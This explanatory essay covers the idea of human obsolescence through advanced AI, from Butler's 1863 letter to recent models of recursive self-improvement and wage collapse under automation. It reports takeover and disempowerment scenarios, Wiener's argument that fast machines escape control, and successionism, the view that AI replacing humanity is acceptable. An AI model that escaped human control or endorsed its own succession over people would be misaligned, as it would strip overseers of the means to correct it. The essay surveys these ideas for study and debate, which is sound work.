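# Human obsolescence through advanced AI: the arguments and the objections

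## What human obsolescence means and where the idea came from

Human obsolescence means that society no longer needs people for the work and decisions that run it, or that people can no longer compete for that work. The phrase is mostly used in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI). The argument is that computer systems will come to do nearly everything people do, better or more cheaply, and that people will then lose their jobs, their say in public affairs, or their place in the world. A version of this worry appeared in a newspaper in 1863, before computers existed.

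People who argue about obsolescence often have different things in mind. At least four claims go under the name:

1. Machines outperform people in intellectual work.
2. People lose paid work, or their work loses most of its value.
3. People lose influence over institutions such as firms, courts, armies and states.
4. Machines replace people, or people die out.

No claim on this list leads to the next by itself, though writers often argue as if it did. Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the late 1990s, yet grandmasters still earn prize money and fees because the public pays to watch people play. People can also stop working without losing their influence. Pensioners vote, own property and can help to bring down a government that cuts pensions. It is unclear whether a whole population could live like that, since today's pensioners depend on other people who work and pay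 taxes. Nor does a group without influence have to die out. Horses and dogs have no say in how people run the world, but people feed and breed them in large numbers.

The later claims can also come true before the earlier ones. Automated telephone menus are worse than receptionists at nearly everything a caller wants, but firms installed them because they cost less. A sufficiently dangerous machine could kill people while they all still had jobs. So evidence for one claim may be poor evidence for another. A machine's high marks in a mathematics exam are direct evidence about its ability to do intellectual work, but only indirect evidence about wages, and hardly any evidence about who controls a parliament.

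### From Butler to Hawking

Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, published his version of the idea on 13 June 1863 in a Christchurch newspaper, The Press. The article, *Darwin Among the Machines*, was signed Cellarius and applied the reasoning of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then less than four years old, to tools. Butler wrote that machines descend from the lever as animals descend from simpler animals, and that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does in nature. His argument doesn't require machines to have desires. In his account, people build their own successors by continually making machines more powerful and better able to regulate themselves. He expected this self-regulation to serve machines as intellect has served humanity.

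Butler did not expect people to die out. He thought man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and would probably live better for it. He reasoned that machines depend on people to build, feed and repair them, so neither side can do without the other. But he recognized that this would protect people only until machines could reproduce without help, and that machinery was already helping to make machinery. He ended the letter to The Press by calling for every machine to be destroyed, and argued that if people could not do this, they had already lost control. It is hard to know how much of this he meant, because the letter also looks forward to a fertile union between two steam engines. Two years later, in the same newspaper, he instead described machines as extensions of the human body that add to what people can do.

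Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the theoretical groundwork for the general-purpose computer, borrowed Butler's conclusion in a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory*. He argued that if thinking machines were possible, they would soon outstrip human powers, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. He therefore expected them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*, though he thought they would improve by learning rather than by people breeding them.

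In the lecture, Turing thought that intellectuals would fear for their jobs but would probably be mistaken, since they would have plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were trying to say. He expected people to lose control but still have work. Historians still disagree about his tone. Some read the remark as a joke, others as a satire on intellectuals who guard their standing. In another talk that year, he said that the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, which suggests that he wasn't panicking.

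The argument about work came from Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In the introduction to *Cybernetics*, written in 1947, Wiener observed that no labourer with a pick can live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. He argued that the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm in this way, and that computing machines would devalue the human brain, "at least in its simpler and more routine decisions". Skilled scientists and administrators might survive, as skilled carpenters and dressmakers had, but once the change was complete, the average person would have nothing to sell that anyone would pay for.

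That is nearly the modern claim about paid work, though Wiener made the harm depend on workers having to compete with machines. He argued that machine labour resembles slave labour economically, and that workers who must compete with slaves have to accept the terms of slaves. His remedy was therefore a society based on values other than buying and selling, which he expected to take a good deal of planning and struggle. He took the warning to one or two senior American trade unionists, who listened sympathetically, but it went no further.

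Wiener later turned from wages to control in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). By then a checkers program could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Wiener argued that a fast machine can escape human control without being more intelligent than people. If it finishes a task before anyone understands its method, criticism comes too late to matter. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The example is weak because the owner could count the unsold bottles. The checkers program is better evidence, but for a smaller point, since its programmer could still switch it off.

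Wiener also thought that people want such machines to be intelligent enough to help and submissive enough to be safe, but that complete intelligence is incompatible with complete submission. He supposed that many Romans must have taken direction from the Greek philosophers they owned. If Wiener was right about this and about speed, people could lose influence well before machines outperformed them at everything.

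In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good added the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. The American roboticist Hans Moravec then went further than Butler, Turing and Wiener and predicted that machines would replace humans outright. *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988) forecast machines equal to humans within forty years, or by 2028. Moravec argued that humans inherit both genes and culture, and that culture is already stored partly outside the body, in libraries and computers. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, he argued, culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next without human bodies. He called this a genetic takeover. It would end the mutual dependence between humans and machines that Butler had expected to keep humans safe.

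Self-sufficient machines would make people dispensable, but the conclusion that people would disappear requires a further premise. Moravec's premise was competition, in which human DNA loses an evolutionary race and is left "out of a job". He was cheerful about this. He saw the machines as humanity's "artificial progeny" and did not think a world they had taken over would be oblivion. The view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity is now called successionism.

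In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking brought the idea to a mass audience as a warning. According to AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014), he told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end humanity because it would redesign itself at an increasing rate, and people, who evolve slowly, could not compete and "would be superseded". The BBC's own report, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, also quoted Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who believed that people would remain in charge "for a decently long time". Hawking added more authority than argument, since Good had already described machines that improve themselves and Moravec had described the evolutionary contest. Hawking's brief remarks went directly from machines that outperform people to the end of the human race, without discussing work or institutions.

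### The terms of the argument

The current debate uses more exact terms than Wiener's steam shovel example. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI able to do all the tasks people can do. Some authors require only cognitive tasks. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) defines AGI this way, which leaves out physical work such as digging a ditch, a large omission when the subject is employment. The paper uses "narrow AI" for systems that do particular tasks, such as recognising images, and "superintelligence" for AI far beyond the best human minds in virtually every field. It rightly objects that the literature often treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing.

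Compute is the computing capacity available to run AI, measured in operations per second. Copying a program costs almost nothing, but every running copy occupies chips and draws power, so the amount of compute limits how much work machines can do at once.

A task is a unit of work small enough that a person or a machine can do all of it, and a job is a bundle of tasks. A translator drafts, checks and deals with clients, and a machine may take over only the drafting. Economists call a machine a substitute for a worker when it replaces the work, and a complement when it makes the work more valuable. One machine can be both. Drafting software substitutes for the translator's drafting, and it complements her checking if cheaper drafts bring in many more documents to check.

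Whether she gains or loses in the end depends on her marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of labour or capital. Suppose ten bakers make 500 loaves a day and an eleventh, equally good, raises the total to 530. A baker's marginal product is then 30 loaves, although the average is about 48. In a competitive market, each of the eleven earns the value of 30 loaves minus the cost of the flour, because the bakery would lose only 30 loaves a day if any one of them left. Total output can therefore rise while pay falls. New ovens that need no attendant would produce more bread, but might well reduce what one more baker adds.

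The labour share is the part of national income that people receive for work rather than for owning machines, land or firms. It can fall even while wages rise. If national income rises from 100 to 300 while total pay rises from 60 to 90, the labour share falls from 60 to 30 per cent, but the same workers earn 50 per cent more. A forecast that the labour share will collapse therefore doesn't imply that workers will be poor, though it does imply that owners will receive most of the income.

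Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative use of a resource. If a set of chips could earn $500 an hour designing drugs, then using them to answer telephones for an hour has an opportunity cost of $500, however small the electricity bill. Economists who expect people to keep paid work rely heavily on this idea.

### Who holds which view

The camps differ mainly in how far down the list of four claims they go. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go to the end and expect superhuman AI to kill everyone, whatever happens to jobs in the meantime. Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and others worry most about institutions, and warn of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence without any seizure of power. Economists are divided. Wassily Leontief compared workers to the horses that engines displaced, and Anton Korinek and Pascual Restrepo have modelled economies in which the labour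 share dwindles. Daron Acemoglu expects more modest effects, and David Autor stresses the work that new technology creates. Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus doubt that current language models will lead to machines that match people. The philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle had more fundamental doubts. Dreyfus questioned whether formal rules could capture human skill, and Searle questioned whether running a program could ever amount to understanding. The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to measuring people by their output. Successionists, of whom the computer scientist Richard Sutton is probably the best known today, accept that machines will succeed humanity and see no reason to resist it.

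## The case that machines will overtake people in intellectual work

The argument that machines will outperform people in intellectual work has four premises:

1. The brain is a physical system that produces intelligence, so people can in principle build a physical system that does the same.
2. The human level is not the highest level of intelligence that a physical system can reach.
3. Software has practical advantages over brains. Its owners can copy it, run it faster, run it without rest, and give every copy what one copy has learned.
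4. Companies and states have strong incentives to keep building more capable machines.

The conclusion is that machines will eventually do intellectual work better than people, unless something stops AI development. It gives no date. I. J. Good's argument about an intelligence explosion is meant to show that the change would be fast, and it could fail even if all four premises of the main argument are true.

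### Brains, copies and speed

In *The Singularity* (2016, first published in 2010), the philosopher David Chalmers supports the first premise with the idea of brain emulation. If the brain is a machine, and engineers could one day reproduce its workings on a computer in enough detail, the computer would be intelligent. Nobody can do this for a human brain today, and AI companies don't build their systems this way. Emulation matters to the argument only because it suggests that engineers could eventually supply everything intelligence needs. They might still need a very long time. The Sun releases energy by fusing hydrogen, for example, but engineers have been working towards fusion power stations since the 1950s.

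Human ability need not be a ceiling for machines. A human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and neither limit applies to a data centre. Games provided early evidence that machines do not stop improving at the human level. In 2017 the company DeepMind gave its program AlphaZero only the rules of chess. After about four hours of playing against itself, AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish, a chess program already far stronger than any person. But chess is a favourable case for machines because it has fixed rules and a clear winner.

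Developers have since used similar trial and error in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, describe this as a way round the shortage of human examples to learn from. They add that the method may not carry over to fields such as biology, where the feedback may have to come from slow and costly experiments.

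The third premise is the easiest to accept. A surgeon takes more than a decade to train, and the next surgeon has to start from the beginning. A company that has trained one good model can run as many copies as its chips allow, and El Louadi and Ben Romdhane point out that whatever one machine learns can pass to the others at once. Today's models learn mostly during training and little in use, though, so this sharing usually happens only when the next version is trained. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that the advantages of digital minds grow as computers become more powerful, while brains stay as they are. But it also says that analogue hardware could in principle use less energy than digital hardware, and that digital machines have to convert signals whenever they deal with the physical world.

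An example shows how much copying and speed could matter. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a model, each as good as a human expert at the work in question. Each copy works five times as fast as the expert. It also runs for all 8,760 hours of the year, while the expert works about 1,750, which gives it five times the hours. The fleet then supplies:

10,000 copies × 5 (speed) × 5 (hours) = 250,000 expert-years of work per year

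If half the output is wrong and useless, 125,000 expert-years remain. But the estimate depends on the doubtful assumption that each copy is as good as an expert at everything the work requires. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so asking a thousand of them to check a result is much less useful than asking a thousand different people. And more experts won't speed up some work, such as a drug trial, which lasts as long as the patients take to respond.

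Chan and colleagues made a similar estimate from real computing capacity. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word). In one set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, and Chan and colleagues count that as a researcher's day. At that rate, OpenAI's daily capacity would be equivalent to 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies now employ. Allowing for error, the range is 2 million to 200 million.

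This estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's systems, and it leaves no capacity for OpenAI's customers. It also measures how much models write in a working day, which may be a poor guide to how much they would need to write to match an expert. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a 2026 newsletter essay, forecasts more modestly that the effective workforce of each leading lab will reach tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands within a year or two. Even that would be a very large change, because a few thousand people do most of the work at each company.

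The incentives to develop AI include the prospect of large profits and, according to El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, the fear among companies and countries that a less scrupulous rival will develop it first. More than 33,000 people signed a call for a moratorium in March 2023, but the companies carried on. According to Chan and colleagues, the leading companies are now spending a larger share of American national income than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such opposition can delay the work in one country, but stopping it everywhere would probably take an agreement between rival states.

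### Good's argument and its weak step

In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" in which human intelligence fell far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

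Good's timing was poor. He thought someone would more probably than not build such a machine within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's collection of his quotations. The larger difficulty is that he wrote "unquestionably" without giving all the reasoning, some of which Chalmers later supplied. Chalmers argued that a machine more intelligent than people can design a better machine than people can. If people designed the first such machine, it can therefore design one better than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor.

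This gives an endless series of better machines, but their total improvement could still be limited. If the first redesign adds 10 points to some score and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the machines improve forever but never gain more than 20 points. Chalmers also discusses a "speed explosion", in which the time between improvements shrinks. Suppose machines take two years to double the speed of computers. Working twice as fast, they take one year for the next doubling, then six months for the one after. If this pattern continued, speed would grow without limit within four years. Good's argument therefore requires each improvement to make the next one easy enough to find, and he gave no reason to think it would.

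Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists, turned this requirement into a condition that researchers can test. They hold the number of human researchers and the supply of chips fixed, and ask what happens when algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient, meaning that developers need correspondingly less compute to train a model of given ability. If the pace of new improvements then rises by more than 1 per cent, progress accelerates by itself. If it rises by exactly 1 per cent, algorithms keep improving at a constant percentage rate, and if it rises by less, progress slows down. The condition for acceleration is:

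*a* + (*b* × *c*) > 1

Here *a* is the effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of new ones, *b* is the effect of more capable AI on that discovery, and *c* is the effect of better algorithms on AI capability. Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, *a* is well below 1, because researchers find the easy ideas first. If *a* were 0.4, then *b* times *c* would have to exceed 0.6. Good in effect argued that *b* and *c* will be large once machines can do research.

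### How much AI is speeding up AI research

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of this loop using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests. They estimate that making algorithms about 15 per cent more efficient raises a model's score by one point. They also assume that 15 per cent more research effort eventually makes algorithms 15 per cent more efficient, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency both seem to have been tripling every year. So if a one-point improvement in a model adds 15 per cent to research effort, the extra effort eventually leads to another one-point improvement, and the process can sustain itself.

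One estimate is that each extra point has so far made engineers about 9 per cent more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain compounds at about 9 per cent a point.

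Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They cite a survey by METR, a non-profit organisation that measures AI capabilities, in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be about 4 per cent a point. But the recent rate could be higher than the average. If the fourfold gain were real and had all come within the last eight points, it would amount to 19 per cent a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is increasing. In a METR (2026) note on the paper, two of them called the estimate "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

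According to AI companies' own figures, AI is doing a fast-growing share of their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from writing code by hand, to copying short pieces from a chatbot, to using agents that write whole files. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80 per cent of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of Anthropic's R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

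These numbers are weaker evidence for Good's step than they look. The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much faster researchers make discoveries, and a 100-fold rise in use is a rise in spending, possibly from a very low base. Cunningham and colleagues cite a more relevant comparison from Anthropic, which concerns judgement. Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, against 50 per cent for models released in 2025. But Anthropic ran that comparison on its own product, and Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) points out that AI's growing role in research does not by itself demonstrate sustained self-improvement. The companies could settle much of this by publishing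 how fast their algorithms improve and what share of the technical advances comes from AI.

Chan and colleagues also ask what would happen if AI did all the research. They use *r*, roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when research labour doubles. In their model, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the automated workforce, so progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed at the average of these estimates and nothing else ran short, each doubling would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took four and a half months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

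That dramatic result depends on a poorly measured number. The 90 per cent ranges for two of the three areas extend below 1, where progress would slow. The estimates also come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. Cunningham and colleagues use a figure of about 1 for a closely related quantity, though they count the compute used in experiments as well as labour. In the model that Chan and colleagues use, an *r* of 1 would mean no acceleration.

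Even a strong feedback loop may run for only a short time. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing the compute for that process to almost nothing nearly doubles the efficiency of training, and then the gains stop until someone improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They also think that, in the near term, AI is more likely to accelerate in narrow areas where answers are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, than across all economically useful work. Machines could then become extraordinary AI researchers but remain poor managers or negotiators, and so fall well short of Good's definition.

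Forecasts do not settle the matter either. In August 2025 a group of experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that effective compute, which combines chips and algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and a group of experienced forecasters gave 8 per cent. Jack Clark of Anthropic said in May 2026 that there was a 60 per cent chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system would be able to build its own successor unaided. These forecasts are compatible, since the research could get harder even if machines did all of it.

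### Which premises sceptics deny

Dreyfus and Searle could accept that the brain is a physical system and still deny that a computer program could therefore do everything the brain does. Other critics doubt the second premise because they deny that intelligence is a single scale on which a machine could pass the human level. LeCun and Marcus object to today's language models rather than to the first premise. Some economists accept the advantages of copying and speed but deny that extra thinking is worth much when experiments, data or chips are scarce. Those who expect regulation, cost or public opposition to hold companies back dispute the fourth premise. Those who think that ideas will keep getting harder to find reject Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

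## How machine labour could lower wages and labour's share of income

In a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), the Nobel Prize-winning economist Wassily Leontief predicted that machines would end people's role as the most important factor of production, just as engines had "first diminished and then eliminated" the role of horses.

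For most of a century, new technology seemed to be good for horses. Railways replaced the stagecoach, but cities and farms needed more horses for the work railways didn't do. The number of American horses rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920, according to Albrecht (2026), in *You are not a horse*. Then cars and tractors spread, and by 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules remained. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, point out that someone in the early 1900s could have cited this record of growth as proof that horses were safe from new technology.

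Horses were as strong in 1960 as in 1920, but their marginal product had fallen. According to Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety*, one more horse was no longer worth its feed and care, so owners had no reason to keep up the numbers. The decline in the horse population illustrates Wiener's point about the labourer and the steam shovel.

The comparison with horses was a poor forecast for the twentieth century. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, which traces the comparison to a 1966 article, notes that American unemployment had been rising from one business cycle to the next and passed 10 per cent in 1982. Leontief seemed to be right until the rise stopped. But the horse population also grew for decades before it fell, so the forecast may only be early.

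People also differ from horses in that they can own property, including the machines that replace them. They can vote, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that they can revolt. According to *Jobs threatened by machines* (2016), Leontief wrote that if horses could have joined the Republicans or the Democrats, they might have got "the necessary appropriation from Congress". Ownership offers limited protection, because most people own so little. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of the population has generally held little more than 5 per cent of total wealth.

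Albrecht replies to Leontief that people are consumers as well as workers. When AI makes a product cheaper, customers spend the savings on something else, which people may be employed to provide. Demand for labour would reach zero only if every dollar went to goods and services that no person had helped to make, move or sell. In an example using percentages Albrecht chose himself, 85 per cent of spending goes to products with no human labour in them, and labour accounts for 30 per cent of the cost of the rest. Labour's share of spending is then 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5 per cent. The argument is a sound answer to the prediction that nobody will work, but it is less reassuring about pay. Brynjolfsson and McAfee also note that demand for transport grew enormously in the twentieth century, but this did not sustain demand for horses.

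Property and votes would help people live without wages, but they would not make an hour of work worth more to an employer. That value depends on what makes labour scarce.

Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, divides economic history by which input limited output. Before the Industrial Revolution it was land, and population grew until one more worker produced barely enough to live on. Industry then made capital and technology plentiful, and labour became the scarce input. Output in the rich countries has since grown about twentyfold, and wages have grown with it. Korinek argues that if AI and robots could do all human work, companies could manufacture the equivalent of workers, and labour would no longer be scarce.

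### Why wages can rise and then fall

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model what would happen during that transition. They break all work down into very small tasks and order these by complexity, measured by how much compute a machine needs to do each one. People can do all the tasks, but at any time machines can do only those below a certain level of complexity. That level rises as computers improve.

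Korinek and Suh also assume the tasks are complements, so plenty of one does not make up for a lack of another. A restaurant that doubles its cooks but hires no more waiters won't serve twice as many meals. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is low when one task is a poor replacement for another. Korinek and Suh generally keep it below 1.

The following example illustrates Korinek and Suh's model with numbers that are not from their calibration. The elasticity is 0.5, there is 1 unit of labour and 4 units of capital (machines), and productivity is 1, so a worker and a machine do the same amount of work on any task that both can do. The share of tasks that machines can do is *s*. As long as labour is scarce, firms put all the machines on those tasks and all the workers on the others, so each automated task gets 4/*s* machines and each remaining task gets 1/(1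 − *s*) workers.

With an elasticity of 0.5, output is the harmonic mean of the amounts of work done on all the tasks. This is the average that applies to speed. Someone who drives half the distance at 20 kilometres an hour and the other half at 100 averages only 33, because the slow half takes up most of the time. In the same way, a badly staffed task holds back the whole economy. The formula for output *Y* is:

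1/*Y* = *s*²/4 + (1 − *s*)²

The wage is labour's marginal product, which works out as:

wage = *Y*² × (1 − *s*)²

If machines can do 60 per cent of tasks, 1/*Y* is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, so output is 4. The wage is 16 × 0.16 = 2.56. The same calculation for other values of *s* gives:

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage | Earnings per machine | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
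| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 2.56 | 0.16 | 80% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 2.56 | 0.36 | 64% |
| 0.7 | 4.7 | 1.99 | 0.68 | 42% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 20% |

At first, automation raises wages. When machines can do half the tasks, each of those tasks has 8 machines and each of the others has only 2 workers. Human work is the bottleneck, so one more worker adds a lot to output. The wage peaks at about 2.62, when machines can do 55 per cent of tasks.

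After that, a second effect outweighs the first. As each new task is automated, its workers move into the remaining tasks, where each extra worker then adds less. Meanwhile the same 4 machines have to cover more tasks and become scarcer. When machines can do 80 per cent of tasks, every task has 5 units of work on it, whether from people or machines. People are no longer a bottleneck, and a worker earns exactly as much as a machine. Automating the last 20 per cent would change nothing, because output is already 5, the total number of workers and machines.

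Labour's share of income falls throughout, even while wages more than double. Wages start to fall while output is still rising, so good growth figures would not rule out such a fall.

The turn from rising to falling wages can also be much sharper. Korinek and Suh work through an economy with ten times as much capital as labour and an elasticity of 0.2. Wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, then drop by about 85 per cent just beyond that point. Workers' past wage gains would not have warned them of the fall.

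So far the number of machines has been fixed, which makes the result too pessimistic, because people invest in more machines when the return on machines rises. If machines can still do 80 per cent of tasks but there are now 9 of them instead of 4, output rises to 9 and the wage to 3.24, because human work is scarce again. Korinek and Suh therefore describe the path of wages as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. Once machines can do every task, adding more of them no longer raises the wage. Nine machines and one worker then produce 10, and the worker earns 1, the same as with 900 machines.

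### Four scenarios

Who wins the race depends on how many hard tasks there are, and how hard. Korinek and Suh simulated four possibilities:

| Scenario | What it assumes | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Complexity has no upper limit, and machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They rise for ever, roughly in step with output, which grows about 2% a year |
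| Baseline AGI | Complexity has a limit, and machines can do every task after 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | The same, but after 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over a large share of tasks, but an endless series of harder ones remains | They collapse, then recover from about year 9 as capital catches up |

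The 20-year and 5-year figures come from a guess that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of today's AI methods, made in 2023 and said he had little confidence in. "Collapse" here means that a worker's pay falls to what a unit of capital earns. With the starting values that Korinek and Suh chose, the wage falls by almost two-thirds, from about 1.4 to 0.5. Output in the AGI scenarios eventually grows by 18 per cent a year, so these societies would be rich even though work paid badly.

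Even if there is no limit to how complex tasks can be, wages collapse if the hard tasks are rare, because machines take them over faster than capital can accumulate. With Korinek and Suh's values, wages grow as long as machines take over less than 18 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, and they grow fastest at 9 per cent. These percentages depend heavily on the assumed productivity of capital, which Korinek and Suh chose for a simulation, so they are not a sound basis for policy. The useful result is that faster automation helps workers up to a point and hurts them beyond it.

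The argument depends on whether there is a limit to how much computation human tasks need, which economics can't settle. Korinek and Suh argue that there may be a limit because the brain is finite, so no task that people do can need infinite computation. They also give reasons against a limit, partly social ones, since a society may reserve some work, such as that of judges, for people. To the common objection that automation will create new jobs, they answer that a new job is mostly a new combination of old tasks. For example, a person who writes instructions for an AI system has to decide what is wanted, write it down, read the result and judge whether to try again, all of which people did before AI existed. On this view, a new occupation protects wages only if it includes something that machines still can't do.

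Even the business-as-usual scenario is fragile, because it assumes that people can build more of everything except workers. When Korinek and Suh add an input in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, and give it 10 per cent of income, wages peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after 25. This happens even though the simulation still has an endless supply of hard tasks. The fixed input limits how much capital is worth accumulating, so capital accumulation falls behind automation.

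If machines also speed up scientific progress, however, each unit of capital and labour produces more, and wages can grow again even after a collapse. Korinek and Suh expect both fixed inputs and automated research to matter, but they didn't model the two together. It is therefore unclear whether wages would stay low after a collapse or recover.

An average would also hide large differences between people. In a version of the model where workers differ in skill, machines overtake the less skilled first and their pay falls to the return on capital, while workers still ahead of the machines earn more than ever. If the skill level that machines can match keeps rising, the number of workers still ahead falls towards zero.

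A government could slow automation. In the baseline AGI scenario, wages keep growing if the government starts slowing it after 14 years, just before they would have collapsed. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually it forgoes almost all the output it could have had. It would then probably be cheaper to let automation continue and give people some of the proceeds.

### Restrepo's economy run on compute

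Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AGI already exists and that compute keeps growing without limit, and asks where wages settle. He takes AGI to mean that, for each kind of valuable work, some finite amount of compute can replace the person who does it. This includes physical work, which computers do by controlling machinery. It also includes a therapist's work, since he reasons that enough compute, perhaps an enormous amount, can make up for the missing human touch.

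He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must expand, or become ever more valuable, for output to keep growing. Producing energy and advancing science may be examples. Supplementary work can stay constant while the economy grows, without its price rising excessively. He suggests hospitality, crafts, customer support and, with some humour, academic economics.

On this argument, firms will eventually automate all bottleneck work. Suppose they left one kind of it to people. The number of people is fixed, so the amount of this work would stay fixed while everything else expanded with compute, and the price of this work would keep rising. A finite amount of compute can do the same work, so at some price using compute would become cheaper. Comparative advantage does not prevent this, because a fixed supply of human labour could not meet the needs of an economy whose compute keeps growing.

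From then on, a worker's contribution is the compute that the worker saves. If replicating one worker takes *c* units of compute, having that worker is the same as having *c* more units. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work and all workers are alike, output is:

*Y* = *v* × (*Q* + *c* × *H*)

Here *Q* is total compute, *H* is the number of workers, and *v* is the output that one unit of compute produces. Before AGI, labour and compute could multiply each other's effect, as a driver and a lorry do, but after AGI their contributions only add together. Each worker earns *v* × *c*, so the wage stays the same however much *Q* grows.

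Suppose that an hour of a surveyor's work takes 200 units of compute to replicate, and that each unit would produce 20 cents' worth of output elsewhere. Her hour is then worth $40, and if she charges $45, her client will use compute instead. If compute and the economy both grow tenfold, she still earns $40 an hour, because ten times the compute does ten times as much of everything and each unit still produces 20 cents' worth of output.

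Restrepo stresses that a worker's wage does not go to zero, because the compute that could replace her has other uses. In his account, AGI makes human skill replicable at a cost, and the wage stays positive as long as that cost does. People who do supplementary work that firms have not automated are also paid, but less than the compute cost of replacing them, because firms would automate their work if they earned more. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, presents this as a finding that most jobs are safe. Restrepo offers it only as an intriguing possibility, and in his model a job that survives has a capped wage.

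Labour's share of income follows from the formula. It can be no larger than *cH* ÷ (*Q* + *cH*), which tends to zero as *Q* grows. To see the size of the effect, take 8 billion people and suppose that replicating each one takes 10¹⁶ operations a second, the low end of the range Restrepo cites for a human brain:

8 × 10⁹ people × 10¹⁶ = 8 × 10²⁵ operations a second

If the world's computers could perform 10²⁸ operations a second, labour's share of income could be at most 8 × 10²⁵ ÷ (10²⁸ + 8 × 10²⁵), or about 0.8 per cent.

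That figure is very sensitive to the estimate for the brain. The high end of Restrepo's range is 10¹⁸, which raises the cap for the same computers to 44 per cent. (Lichtenberg gives 10¹⁸ as the capacity of all human brains together, but it is the figure for one.) Restrepo puts today's computers at about 10²¹, so capacity would have to grow ten-million-fold to reach 10²⁸. It grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, and at that pace the rest would take about 63 years, though growth has been faster since. At the long-run ceiling he cites, 10⁵⁴, labour's share of income would be negligible whichever estimate for the brain is right.

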